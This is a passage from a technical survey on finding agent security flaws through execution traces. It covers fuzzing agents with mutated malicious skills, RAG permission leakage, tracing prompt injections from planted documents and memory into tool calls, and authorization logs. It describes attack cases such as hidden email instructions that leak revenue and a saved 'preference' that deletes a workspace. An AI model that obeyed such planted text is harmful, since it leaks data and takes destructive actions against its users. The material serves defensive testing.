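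Execution evidence also reduced false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith, which looks for such flaws by analysing source code, on the same applications, and only 10 of its 342 reports were real vulnerabilities. All 34 of AgentFuzz's reports were real, because it reports a flaw only after test data has reached the dangerous operation in a running application. LLMSmith also checks for fewer kinds of dangerous operation, which explains many of the flaws it missed but not its false alarms.

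*Autonomy Comes with Costs* extends this type of fuzzing to attacks that exhaust an agent's computing resources and reports 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. Counts like these are good evidence that grey-box fuzzing finds real flaws, but they do not show how many of those flaws a black-box fuzzer would have found.

### Results on newer models

The models in VeriGrey's main experiment are now well behind the leading ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable add-ons called skills. They ran OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, using ten malicious skills from its public registry. On each model, only one of the ten worked in its original form. After VeriGrey altered them, with at most 20 runs per skill, ten worked on Kimi K2.5, nine on Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. This test had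 no black-box comparison, so it shows that the whole method still works on these models, but not how much the traces contribute.

A later experiment, in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), rewards partial progress. It compares the agent's tool calls with a reference path, the list of calls that would complete the attack. The score is the number of these calls the agent made in order, starting with the first, divided by the length of the path. If the path is search_documents, find_contact, send_email and the agent stops after find_contact, the score is 2/3. A fuzzer that checks only for final success would score the same run 0.

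Zhu and Yang use these scores to train a language model that writes the planted text. In AgentDojo's messaging workplace, 77.1% of this model's attacks succeeded, compared with 58.3% for the strongest competing automatic method. But the difference is not due to traces alone, because the model refines a fixed set of templates while the competing methods write text freely. The messaging test had only 16 pairs of user task and attack goal, and the main target was Qwen3-4B, a small model, so the experiment is weak evidence about the best current agents.

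*T-MAP* (2026) has a more useful comparison. The attacker is a user who asks the agent to do something harmful. Through MCP, the agent has access to real tools for running code, messaging, email, web browsing or files. The search covers 64 combinations of harm and attack style and keeps the best request found for each. The main target is GPT-5-mini.

An evolutionary search, which adapts successful requests to new combinations, led the agent to complete the harmful action in 32.5% of cases on average. The full method, which also analyzes the traces, raised the average to 57.8%. The gain was smaller for running code (48.4% to 56.2%) than for web browsing (3.1% to 37.5%).

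The full method uses traces in two ways. It keeps a tally of which tools work when called one after the other, with reasons for the failures, and it analyzes earlier attempts for the causes of success and failure. In a separate ablation, the full method scored 58.4%. Without the tally it scored 45.7%, and the share of attempts that ended in tool errors rose from 11% to 20%. Without the analysis of earlier attempts it scored 49.8%. In the code-running environment, the full method also beat the evolutionary search on all nine target models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, though the Claude models continued to refuse relatively often.

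These tests took place in isolated environments without the permission checks and user confirmations that many real deployments have, so the success rates may not hold in those deployments. The comparison between methods is more informative, and one result suggests that access to traces is not enough. Another method tested in *T-MAP* read the trace of each failed request and rewrote the request based on it. It succeeded in only 15.6% of cases, less than half the rate of the evolutionary search, which did no trace analysis but reused requests that had worked elsewhere. A tester is likely to learn more by comparing a failed run with a successful one than by studying the failed run alone.

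## Retrieved documents as evidence of access-control failure

A document search ranks chunks by how well they match the question, regardless of the user's permissions. Unless the application also checks permissions, a chunk from a confidential document reaches the model whenever it matches well enough. A tester can detect this by checking the chunks in the trace against the permissions of their source documents, even if the reply never quotes those chunks.

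### Relevance without permission

Most RAG applications convert each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They convert the question the same way, and the database returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. The sales assistant's search returned d4, the legal department's chunk, because it was a good match for a question about the customer's discount. Confidential documents on a subject are often the best match for questions about it.

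Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. Under their definition, a secure search returns only the documents in this set:

```text
{ d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ  and  P(u, d) = permit }
```

D is the document collection, q the query, u the user and θ the lowest relevance score that counts as a match. P is the access policy, which returns permit or deny. An ordinary search checks only whether a document's relevance score for q is at least θ, and does not apply P.

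Many databases return a fixed number of closest matches instead of everything above a threshold. Under the equivalent rule for these databases in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), a search by someone in a given role must return only vectors that the role may read.

### The permission-lookup test

The second condition can serve as a test of any trace that lists the retrieved documents:

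```text
for each retrieval span:
    for each chunk in gen_ai.retrieval.documents:
        document = the file that the chunk came from
        result   = could this user open the document when the span started?
        if "no":       possible violation, so check the prompt
        if "unknown":  find out why the document has no permissions
```

The tester needs to know who made each request, but the standard fields do not record this. Test accounts with known rights solve the problem. The tester also needs a way to look up permissions. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports permission verification for ACL-enabled knowledge bases* (2026) describes a lookup tool for Amazon's workplace assistant. An administrator picks a document and enters a user's email address, and the tool shows whether the user has access or that it found no access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups who may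 open the document. Companies that use the permission system OpenFGA can use it to check whether a user has the "can_view" right on a document. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* recommends that the application itself make this check on every candidate document before any of them reach the model.

A document without an access-control list (ACL) needs attention because some applications treat it as open to everyone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Protection Is Not One Event*. When all permission labels were present, a filter applied before the search blocked the restricted documents. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system let unlabelled documents through, the models copied protected text word for word at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%.

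For the sales assistant, three documents pass the test and one, d4, fails. The recorded prompt contains the text of d4, so the exchange fails the trace test, although it would pass endpoint testing.

### Four cases that look alike in the retrieval span

A forbidden chunk in the retrieval span can mean several things, and the tester needs the other spans to tell them apart.

| Case | Prompt in the model-call span | Response | Violation? |
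|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and quoted | Contains d4 | Repeats wording from d4 | Yes, and the user has received the content |
| Retrieved and unquoted, but shaping the answer | Contains d4 | Has no wording from d4, but would differ without it | Yes |
| Retrieved, then filtered out | Does not contain d4 | Has nothing from d4 | Usually not |
| Permitted only by outdated permissions in the index | Contains d4 | May or may not quote d4 | Yes, by the rules in force at the time |

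The tester can check whether an unquoted chunk shaped the answer by running the request again without it. For the sales assistant, a different discount would suggest that the model had relied on d4, though answers also vary from run to run. An unchanged "12%" would not settle the question if another chunk also states the figure. *Whose record is this?* (2026), a study of assistants that store personal records, found that even when their answers were correct, models used records they should not have at "nontrivial rates" with all four interfaces it tested. The tester can report the violation without showing that the chunk shaped the answer, because the prompt already contains the forbidden text.

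Applications often filter retrieved documents after the search, and if content capture is off, a filtered chunk and a leaked one can look the same in the trace. A separate span for the filter would help distinguish them, if the developers recorded one. Otherwise, the tester can plant a restricted document containing an invented fact and ask about it from an account without access. If the assistant repeats the fact, the document got past the filter, but the test is inconclusive if it doesn't.

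If the application sends the full list to another company's ranking service before filtering it, the forbidden text leaves the application even when the filter works.

For the same reason, it matters where a study counts exposure. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Namboothiri in which applications that searched first and filtered afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries. That figure is weak evidence of what users or models received unless the study counted exposure after filtering.

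### Permissions that change after indexing

Outdated permissions are harder to spot because the application did check access, and the check allowed the document. Search systems often store a copy of each document's permissions in the index. Microsoft warns that Azure AI Search enforces the permissions last written to the index, so a change at the source has no effect until someone updates the affected documents in the index.

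Suppose the index copies permissions from the document system every night. At 10:00, the legal department removes the sales team's access to the document behind d4. At 11:00, the employee asks about the discount, and the index still lists sales as permitted. A tester who checks the index will pass this request, and one who checks the document system will fail it. The second tester is right about the permissions, though the company may have knowingly accepted a delay of up to a day in updating the index.

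The length of the delay depends on the product and the data source. For files in Amazon S3, a storage service, AWS says that permission changes take effect in its Quick assistant at the next sync, so the longest delay is the time between syncs. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes a stricter design for its Bedrock service, which checks with the source system at the time of the query whether the user still has access to each returned document. Bedrock can do this for SharePoint, Google Drive and several other sources, but not for S3 or custom connections.

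Looking up permissions long after the test can also create false findings. If the employee worked in the legal department when they asked the question and moved to sales a week later, permissions checked after the move will make a legitimate retrieval look like a leak. The tester should record the permissions during the test or get the document system's history of permission changes.

### Measured leakage with and without a permission check

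Arceo and Narsing measured the gap in a system with three tenants. A tenant is a customer or department whose data must stay separate within a shared system. The finance, engineering and legal tenants each had 100 synthetic documents, with some overlap in topics. In each configuration, Arceo and Narsing sent 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents, and 90 more that used prompt injection, such as text disguised as a debugging request.

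Their main measure is the cross-tenant leakage rate:

```text
cross-tenant leakage rate =
    probes that returned at least one unauthorised chunk / all cross-tenant probes
```

The rate counts what the search returned, whether or not the reply repeated it. A tester can calculate the same rate from retrieval spans and a permission lookup.

The four configurations differ in whether the system checked permissions (gating) and in whether the loop of searches, model calls and tool calls ran in the client (the software on the user's side) or on the server.

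| Where the loop ran | Gating | Cross-tenant leakage rate | Injection probes that leaked | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) | 4.2 s |
| Client | On | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.9 s |
| Server | Off | 98% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) | 7.6 s |
| Server | On | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.9 s |

Without gating, plain requests caused leaks more often than injection attempts did, because a direct question was the best way to match the forbidden document. Gating added about 19 milliseconds to each search, which is too little to notice beside the seconds the model takes.

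Of the two results of zero cross-tenant leakage, the one from the client-side loop is less reassuring, because a user who alters the client can skip the gated search and call an ungated one. A tester who sees no leakage in traces from an unmodified client should therefore also try to reach the search directly.

In a second experiment, Arceo and Narsing measured how much late filtering reduces recall, the share of the right documents that appear among the first five results. The system fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then removed those the user could not read.

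| Chunks in the collection | Recall in the top five |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Nothing leaked at any collection size, but in the larger collections, other tenants' chunks took nearly all the places in the search results. In a trace, this would appear as a long list in the retrieval span and very little document text in the prompt. Applying the permission filter during the search avoids this problem, and databases that did so kept recall at 1.000.

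### What the synthetic test leaves out

Every probe behind the 98% to 100% leak rate asked for another tenant's documents, which most employees seldom do, so the rate is not an estimate of how often real assistants leak. In a separate benchmark, ungated search leaked in 52% of queries. That rate also depends on how Arceo and Narsing constructed the data, because they built the vectors so that different tenants' documents were about 95% similar.

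Finding no leaks in 300 probes is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%, even if the probes were a random sample of such requests. More importantly, each document belonged to exactly one tenant, its ownership label never changed, and a mock login service always identified the user correctly. Real companies have nested groups, shared folders, former employees and misplaced files. The experiment shows that a gate can enforce correct permissions, but it did not test how often a company's permissions are correct. Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, were also testing their own framework, OGX.

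### Database checks and learned filters

In an October 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues sorted 118 papers on protecting RAG systems by what each experiment measured. In 26 of them, the main measure was whether the system kept restricted documents from being retrieved or used. They found a sharp divide between fixed permission checks, which eliminated leakage when the labels were clean, and filters in which a model judges what the user may see.

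*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports that, with a fixed check, leakage between tenants fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The 0.2% was two queries that leaked because of simulated bugs in an application's filter, so it does not measure how often such bugs occur in practice.

The permission condition in Budigi and Sirigiri's sample query is part of the query text, so a developer could leave it out of the next query. This weakens their argument that the design leaves no application filter to forget. PostgreSQL, the database they used, also offers row-level security, which attaches the rule to the table so that it covers every query from an ordinary account. A tester should ask whether an application uses row-level security or puts the condition in each query. The database may limit the choice. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that MySQL has no built-in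 row-level security and that the usual workaround recovers most but not all of the protection.

The survey also credits the zero leakage in *Securing the Agent* to checks inside the database engine, but the database in that experiment, sqlite-vec, could not filter by permission during a search. The framework checked the user's right to the document store before the search and filtered the chunks afterwards. The result is therefore stronger evidence for applying fixed rules to every request than for running them in any particular place.

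*ARBITER* (2025) is a learned filter that uses a language model to judge whether a question and its answer suit the user's role. According to Liu and colleagues, it did worse than a simple static filter, scoring 0.89 against 0.93 to 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. *ARBITER* itself reports a performance gap to close before deployment.

*Contextual Candour* (2026) tested a second pass that removes restricted content from a finished answer. Qwen-2.5-14B leaked in 46.52% of cases with only a policy in its prompt. Using the same model as the filter cut this to 33.81%, and using the stronger GPT-5.1 cut it to 10.42%. Training the original model to follow the policy did better, with leaks in 6.28% of cases. A tester should run the same request several times against such a filter, because one clean trace is weak evidence about the next run.

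Some agents choose which records to open, so the access check depends partly on the model's judgement. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) gave agents 12 kinds of task in which they had to establish that access was allowed before reading a record. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models, passed 86.1% of the time unaided, so it still read some records too early. It passed every time with a checklist, though the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A tester would look in the trace for a span that reads a record before any span that establishes the right to do so.

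### Several recipients with different rights

The condition for secure retrieval has one user in it, but an assistant's output often reaches several people. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose that everyone involved in an interaction must have access to any content the model uses. If R is the set of those people, the second condition becomes:

```text
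P(r, d) = permit   for every r in R
```

One example is an assistant that drafts email. Bob writes to Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. Alice asks for a draft reply. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds that revenue is $7 million, and suggests 7 May. The reply looks normal, so Alice sends it, and Bob learns the figure.

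The single-user lookup would pass this check because Alice may read her own mail, but a lookup for Bob would fail. If Bob had copied in a third person, Charlie, the application would have to check Charlie's rights as well. Likewise, if the assistant writes in a shared document, the application would have to check the rights of everyone who can read it.

For the sales assistant, the people involved are the employee and the outside buyer in the email's arguments. The buyer almost certainly has no access to any of the four source documents, so d1, d2 and d3 now fail along with d4. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from confirming a discount even when the company wants it to. Bhatt and colleagues allow for this by letting the user explicitly consent to sharing the content when a person reviews the draft, but would keep such content out of the prompt if the assistant sends messages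 without review. A tester should therefore look for the employee's consent before reporting d1 to d3 as violations.

In the sales assistant's trace, the search came before the model's request to send an email, so a permission check during the search could not have covered the buyer. The Cloud Security Alliance describes this as a general weakness of agents in shared workspaces, because the agents check permissions at retrieval but not when other people see the output. The tester has to take the recipients from the tool span and repeat the lookup for each one.

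Even then, the lookup can miss a leak because it checks each document separately. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) lists "aggregation inference" among the problems that ordinary access control does not fully solve. For example, a user may be allowed to read a list of project budgets and a list of project staff, so every chunk would pass the lookup, but the user could learn someone's salary only when the assistant combines the two lists.

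### Whether an unquoted chunk does any harm

A developer who receives the finding about d4 may reply that nobody was harmed, because the employee saw "12%", which they were entitled to know, and none of the legal document's text.

Some policies support this reply. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy permits. For instance, a company could let its assistant use salary records to calculate an average for staff who cannot open those records. Under such a policy, a forbidden chunk in the prompt is not a violation, so the tester has to show that the user could extract its content.

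That may take only a few questions. Liu and colleagues tested models that could draw on protected documents but not quote them. A guard deleted any run of eight words that matched the source, which reduced verbatim copying to zero. An attacker who adapted each question to the previous reply still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B within three questions, up from 3.3% after one. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so stronger ones may reveal less, but the increase shows that one harmless reply is weak evidence that the documents are protected. A filter that looks for the revenue figure as text would likewise find nothing to block in Bob's meeting date.

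If the company has no special policy for its assistant, the legal document's ordinary permissions apply, and the sales employee is not allowed to use it through any tool. Once the document is in the prompt, only the model's choice of words can keep its contents from the employee. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything in its prompt, so they require the permission check to happen before the application builds the prompt. The trace is enough for the tester to report the retrieval of d4 as an access-control failure, but the tester should claim that the employee learned its contents only if a reply reveals them.

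## Tool arguments and intermediate prompts as evidence of injected instructions

A retrieved chunk can do harm even if the user is allowed to read it, because an outsider may have planted a prompt injection in the document. The sales employee asked only about a discount, but the assistant also emailed someone outside the company. To find out whether a document caused that email, a tester follows its text from where it entered the application, through the assembled prompt, to the arguments of the tool call.

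### Tracing the recipient's address

Testers can work faster by starting from a tool call and tracing it backwards, because an assistant reads many texts but makes few calls that affect the outside world. *CausalArmor* (2026), a paper on blocking prompt injection, separates privileged tools, which execute, write or send something, from tools that only search or read. It also divides what the model reads into the user's request, trusted material such as the developer's instructions, and untrusted text from outside sources. The tester picks a call to a privileged tool and checks which of these three sources its arguments came from.

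In span 4, the recipient is buyer@customer.example. Suppose that d2 comes from an order form that the customer filled in, and that one line asks the reader to confirm any discount by email to that address. The tester searches the trace for the address:

| Where the tester looks | Who wrote the text | Address found? |
|---|---|---|
| The question and earlier turns of the conversation | Employee | No |
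| System instructions and tool definitions | Developer | No |
| d1, d3 and d4 | Company staff | No |
| d2, in the retrieval span and in the recorded prompt | Customer | Yes |
| The send_email request in the model's response | Model | Yes, with the identifier call_7Qd2 |
| The arguments on the tool span | Model, passed on by the application | Yes, with the same identifier |

The matching identifiers show that the application ran the call the model requested. The other rows show that the address came from d2 and not from the employee, provided the search covered everything the employee supplied. That includes saved preferences and every earlier trace with the same conversation identifier, since the employee may have typed the address a few turns earlier.

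The address would also match if d2 were an ordinary contact sheet and the company wanted such emails, so the match alone does not show that d2 is an attack. The tester therefore reads the text around the address and checks whether anything the employee or developer wrote would account for the email.

### Presence, flow and cause

A finding about this email could make three claims, in rising order of strength:

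| Claim | What it takes to establish it | Sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the text was in the prompt before the call | The recorded prompt and the order of the steps | Established |
| Flow: the argument contains the text | A match, and no other likely source | Established for the address |
| Cause: the model would not have made the call without the text | A comparison with what happens when the text is missing | Open |

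The presence of outside text in a trace is weak evidence by itself, because assistants constantly read such text before doing legitimate work. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 test scenarios, half of them designed so that untrusted text reaches or influences a sensitive tool call. Its baseline, FIDES, treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of such a flow. FIDES flagged 108 of the 200 scenarios with a flow and 106 of the 200 without one, which is no better than guessing. It is designed to enforce rules while an agent runs, where some false alarms may be acceptable, but a tester can't report findings based on these flags.

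Cai and colleagues' own tool, NeuroTaint, also compares content. It looks for a unique marker added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. Finally, it compares the argument with the source one passage at a time, because a single planted sentence barely affects the overall meaning of a long web page. If no comparison finds a match, it tests for influence without copied text. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms.

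Paraphrase caused most of NeuroTaint's misses. It found all 60 flows that left a marker or shared wording with the source, but only 75 of the 85 that it had to recognise by meaning. Some flows preserve neither the wording nor the meaning of the source, as when Bob's hidden instruction made Alice's assistant turn revenue of $7 million into a proposed meeting on 7 May.

Most of the false alarms were coincidental matches, in which the argument was on the same topic as the untrusted text or the model could have known the content already. The "12%" in the body of the sales assistant's email could be such a match, because several chunks may state the discount. A full email address is much less likely to match by chance. A tester who can plant a document can remove most of the remaining doubt by using an address invented for the test and found nowhere else.

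Showing that injected text caused a step is harder, because it depends on what would have happened without that text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates links that the software records as they happen from links that someone infers afterwards. It classes causal dependence as inferred and does not treat the order of two steps as evidence that one depended on the other. It makes an exception for steps that the application's own code starts in response to an event. For example, if code sends a confirmation whenever a form arrives, the log is enough to prove that the form caused the confirmation. When a model chooses the step, proof normally requires running the request again with the suspect text removed.

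Sometimes a tool call has no argument to match. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository. Text on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and later clear its own working memory. The command that clears the memory takes no arguments, so a text search cannot connect it to the page.

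For such cases, NeuroTaint replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and asks a second model whether the agent would still make the call. In 37 of 40 scenarios, the second model's answer matched the one implied by how Cai and colleagues designed the scenario. The second model only predicts the agent's behavior and assigns its own confidence score, so its answer can justify running the experiment but can't replace it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, partly because the agent avoided some of the sensitive calls and the scoring still counts those as missed flows.

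Searching a trace for copied text is worth trying even when the influence looks indirect. Cai and colleagues illustrate influence without copied content with an example in which a poisoned search result redirects an agent to a data-stealing tool. But the attacker's web address appears in both the search result and the tool's arguments, so a text search would find the match.

### Instructions carried over in memory

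Some assistants save notes and reload them in later sessions. An instruction can then enter in one session and take effect in a later one, whose trace begins with what looks like a harmless read from memory.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, reproduced an attack on the personal assistant OpenClaw. The attacker disguised a command to delete the assistant's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the assistant saved it as a user preference. In a later session, the assistant retrieved the saved preference and deleted the workspace. A tester who had only the later session's trace could wrongly conclude that the user had asked for the deletion.

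The two traces need a link that survives storage. NeuroTaint saves a label for the original source with each note and restores the label when the agent retrieves the note. Many memory systems lose this information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, the memory system merged older notes and dropped the limits that came with the source, so a claim seemed to have more authority than it had originally.

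Shah and Kathrotia propose that the application write a record each time information moves into or out of the prompt, the conversation history, long-term memory or the outside environment. When a component writes a note to memory, the record would identify that component, the source passages and their trust labels. It would also contain a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. The same applies when an application summarises a long conversation to save space, because the summary can lose the source of a statement and restrictions the user set.

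Even a complete prompt may not show everything that influenced the model. Model servers cache the results of processing earlier text. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the server kept this cache after the agent had abandoned a line of work. The cache changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

### The model's recorded reasoning

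Some traces include the model's reasoning before a call. For span 4, this might read, "The order form asks for confirmation by email, so I will send one." The model generated this text just as it generated the answer, so it doesn't prove what caused the call. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. Wang and colleagues classify links based on such statements as "declared", their weakest category.

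The agent's stated reasoning is still a useful lead. AgentTracer, a tool by Yao and colleagues, uses it to infer which document or tool result led to which call, and keeps a link only if the agent made the call. This filters out plans the agent never carried out, but it would not catch a false explanation for a real call. In the order-form example, the tester can use the stated reasoning to decide which chunk to remove in a rerun.

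Reasoning text can also sway whoever reads the trace. In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to judge whether attacks had succeeded. When they deleted the agent's reasoning and left the tool calls and results unchanged, the judge reversed its security verdict in 12% of runs. A judge that could also use tools to inspect the files reversed its verdict in 16.4%. The comparison did not include a second reading of the unchanged trace, so some of these reversals may be ordinary variation.

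### Graphs of agent runs

The span tree does not connect these pieces of evidence. In the sales assistant's trace, the retrieval, the model call and the email all have the agent span as their parent, so no line runs from the search to the email. A graph can add that line:

```text
d2, written by the customer
  -> prompt in span 3           exact text match
  -> request for send_email     address matches, cause open
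  -> send_email in span 4       same call identifier
```

Researchers build such graphs in several ways. *AgentArmor* (2025) treats a trace like a computer program, drawing one graph for the order of execution and another for the movement of data, then combining them. Li and colleagues' Agent-BOM has one layer for lasting components, such as tools and long-term memory, and another for what happens during a run, such as goals, decisions and actions. An audit finds a suspicious node, follows the links back to a source and forward to an effect, then checks recorded properties such as whether the source was trusted and whether the user had confirmed the action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing instrumentation leaves gaps in the graph.

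AgentTracer adds a comparison with what the user asked for:

1. It starts from a call that someone has already found suspicious and takes the part of the log back to the nearest user request.
2. It links each successful call to the document, message or other item that prompted it, according to the agent's reasoning.
3. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, targets and conditions, including supporting steps such as opening a file before sending it.
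4. It marks the calls that fall outside the list and follows them back from the suspicious call.
5. If the path begins with outside content, it reports an injection. Otherwise, the agent may simply have made a mistake.

The question to the sales assistant permits a search and an answer but no email, so AgentTracer would probably mark span 4 and trace it to d2. This result depends on the list. AgentTracer wrongly marked 3.5% of the legitimate links in 100 runs without injections.

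### How well automated readers find the faulty step

AgentTracer found the exact log line where the injected text entered in 94.2% of 600 successful attacks. On a separate sample of 100 attacks, Yao and colleagues compared it with other methods, using the same language model wherever a method needed one:

| Method | Correct entry point | Share of reported calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|
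| AgentTracer | 94% | 93.2% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 53.6% |
| Codex, a general coding agent, reading the log | 70% | 51.0% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 45.9% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 91.4% |

NeuroTaint detected 98% of these attacks but located the entry point in only 40%, so an alert that an injection occurred is much weaker evidence than a named source. Yao and colleagues rebuilt some competing methods from their published descriptions, which may have lowered those methods' scores. AgentTracer also started from a known suspicious call in every case, which testers often don't have.

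Without that starting point, results are far worse. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested language models on 275 traces from five multi-agent systems, 250 of which contained one of ten operational faults, such as a slow tool, a corrupted result or a task sent to the wrong agent. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the responsible component in 31% of the cases that had one, and got both right in 22%. These faults are not injections, and leading proprietary models might do better, but the test is closer to being given a trace and asked what went wrong.

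A bypassed guardrail was the hardest fault to recognise. No model listed it among its top three guesses in more than one of 25 cases. The trace contained a "pass" that looked like any other approval. Giving the models a normal run of the same request for comparison helped with some faults, raising one model's detection of oversized inputs by 55 percentage points, but did not help with the bypassed guardrail.

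What a trace records can matter more than who or what reads it. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and tried to trace each one back automatically. They found the exact step in 10.8% of runs using OpenTelemetry's GenAI spans, 16.7% using a log of tool calls, and 98.3% using their own records of information moving between stores. They chose both the faults and the fields that would reveal them, so the 98.3% does not estimate the success rate in real incidents. The rate fell to 48.3% when they removed the fields that link each passage to its source, which suggests that those fields are worth requesting from developers.

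### Why a recorded call does not prove its effect

All of this evidence stops at the tool call. What the tool did next may be missing from the trace, especially if the attacker's instructions are in the tool's code. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a script called audit.py while editing a document. The script secretly creates a directory, and a later step deletes it:

| Moment | Tool-call record | Does the directory exist? |
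|---|---|---|
| Before the script | Ordinary editing | No |
| After the script | A call to run audit.py | Yes |
| After the cleanup | A cleanup step | No |

The record contains the call but not the directory, and an assessor who inspects at the end finds nothing wrong. The opposite error can also occur. If a script tries to download malware with a program that is not installed, the record contains a call that did no harm.

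Fu and colleagues' benchmark, RAS-Eval, therefore pairs the tool-call record with snapshots of the environment taken throughout the run. Its rules cover the whole sequence, for example that a certain directory must not exist at any point. To measure what the snapshots contribute, Fu and colleagues scored the same attacks with less and less information:

| Where the attacker hid the instructions or code | Success rate with all snapshots | Final snapshot only | Tool calls only |
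|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a tool's result | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Text in a tool's description | 90.5% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Code in an add-on skill | 94.5% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Code in a tool | 100.0% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| All 800 attacks | 93.8% | 73.9% | 47.0% |

The tool-call record is enough to detect injected text, probably because the model has to make further calls to obey it, and the record includes those calls. It misses nearly everything when the attack is hidden code. RAS-Eval keeps its snapshots manageable by recording only the facts its rules refer to, so they can miss harm that no rule covers.

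The sales assistant's email needs the same kind of check, because the result "sent" comes from the tool itself. The tester can plant a document containing an address they control and then look in that mailbox. A message there proves that the email left the company.

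## Recorded permission checks and what they prove

The application could have refused to send the email, whatever text led the sales assistant to request it. Some applications check each tool call against a set of rules before running it and record the result in the trace, where a tester can see which rule applied. But the check behind an "allow" is often narrower than it seems, and a call may still have run after a "deny" was recorded.

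### The parts of an authorization decision

A complete record of an authorization decision has six parts. For span 4, the email, they might be:

| Part | Sales assistant |
|---|---|
| Identity | The sales employee, acting through the assistant |
| Action | Send an email |
| Resource | The employee's company mailbox |
| Argument values | The recipient, buyer@customer.example |
| Rule | Sales staff may email addresses in the customer database |
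| Result | Allow |

Whether the employee had authorised the assistant to act for them needs separate evidence.

A guardrail checks content, though its verdict can look like a permission check in a trace. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* is a proposal for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In one of its examples, an agent tries to email a social security number and a card number to bob@example.com. The guardrail blocks the call because it detects both numbers in the body. It does not check whether the user may write to Bob, so a harmless message would pass the same rule whoever sent it.

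If a model refuses by replying that it can't delete a record, no code has blocked the deletion, and a differently worded request or a different model may produce the tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely between models, and the comparison has no confidence interval. Still, a company that switches to a cheaper model could lose the refusals its tester saw, whereas a check in the application's code would stay in place.

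Some products record permission decisions separately from tool results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, logs an "accept" or "reject" for each tool call and the source of that decision, such as a configuration setting, a script or the user. The decision and the tool's result share an identifier, so a tester can pair them. An "accept" from a configuration setting means no person approved that particular call.

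### A denied deletion, span by span

The Kubernetes proposal also traces a call that fails a permission check. A customer-support agent tries to run delete_customer_data on customer 12345. The request goes through a gateway, a server that sits between the agent and its tools. In outline, the trace looks like this:

```text
gen_ai.agent.chat                  status OK
  gen_ai.tool.call                 delete_customer_data, status OK
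    mcp.gateway.request            HTTP 403 (forbidden), status ERROR
      mcp.authorization            action deny, outcome success, status ERROR
        mcp.authorization.rule     default-deny, implicit true
      mcp.audit.log                authorization_failure, status OK
```

The agent's tool span has the status "OK" even though the gateway refused the request. A tester with only the agent's spans might report that the agent deleted a customer's data.

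The record contains most of the six parts. An error message gives the user's role (`support_agent`) and the missing privilege (`customer_data.delete`). The ruleset is `crm_data_access_policy`. The customer number is in the request but not in any of the spans shown, although Kube Agentic Networking notes that its examples leave out some attributes.

The authorization span has two result fields because a check can go wrong independently of what it decides. The field event.action records what the gateway did with the request, and event.outcome records whether the check itself worked. Together they separate four situations:

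| Action | Outcome of the check | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Success | The rules permitted the call |
| Deny | Success | The rules refused the call |
| Deny | Failure | The check broke and the gateway refused the call to be safe |
| Allow | Failure | The check broke and the gateway let the call through |

The last row is a vulnerability, and a single field reading "allow" would hide it. The outcome can also be "unknown".

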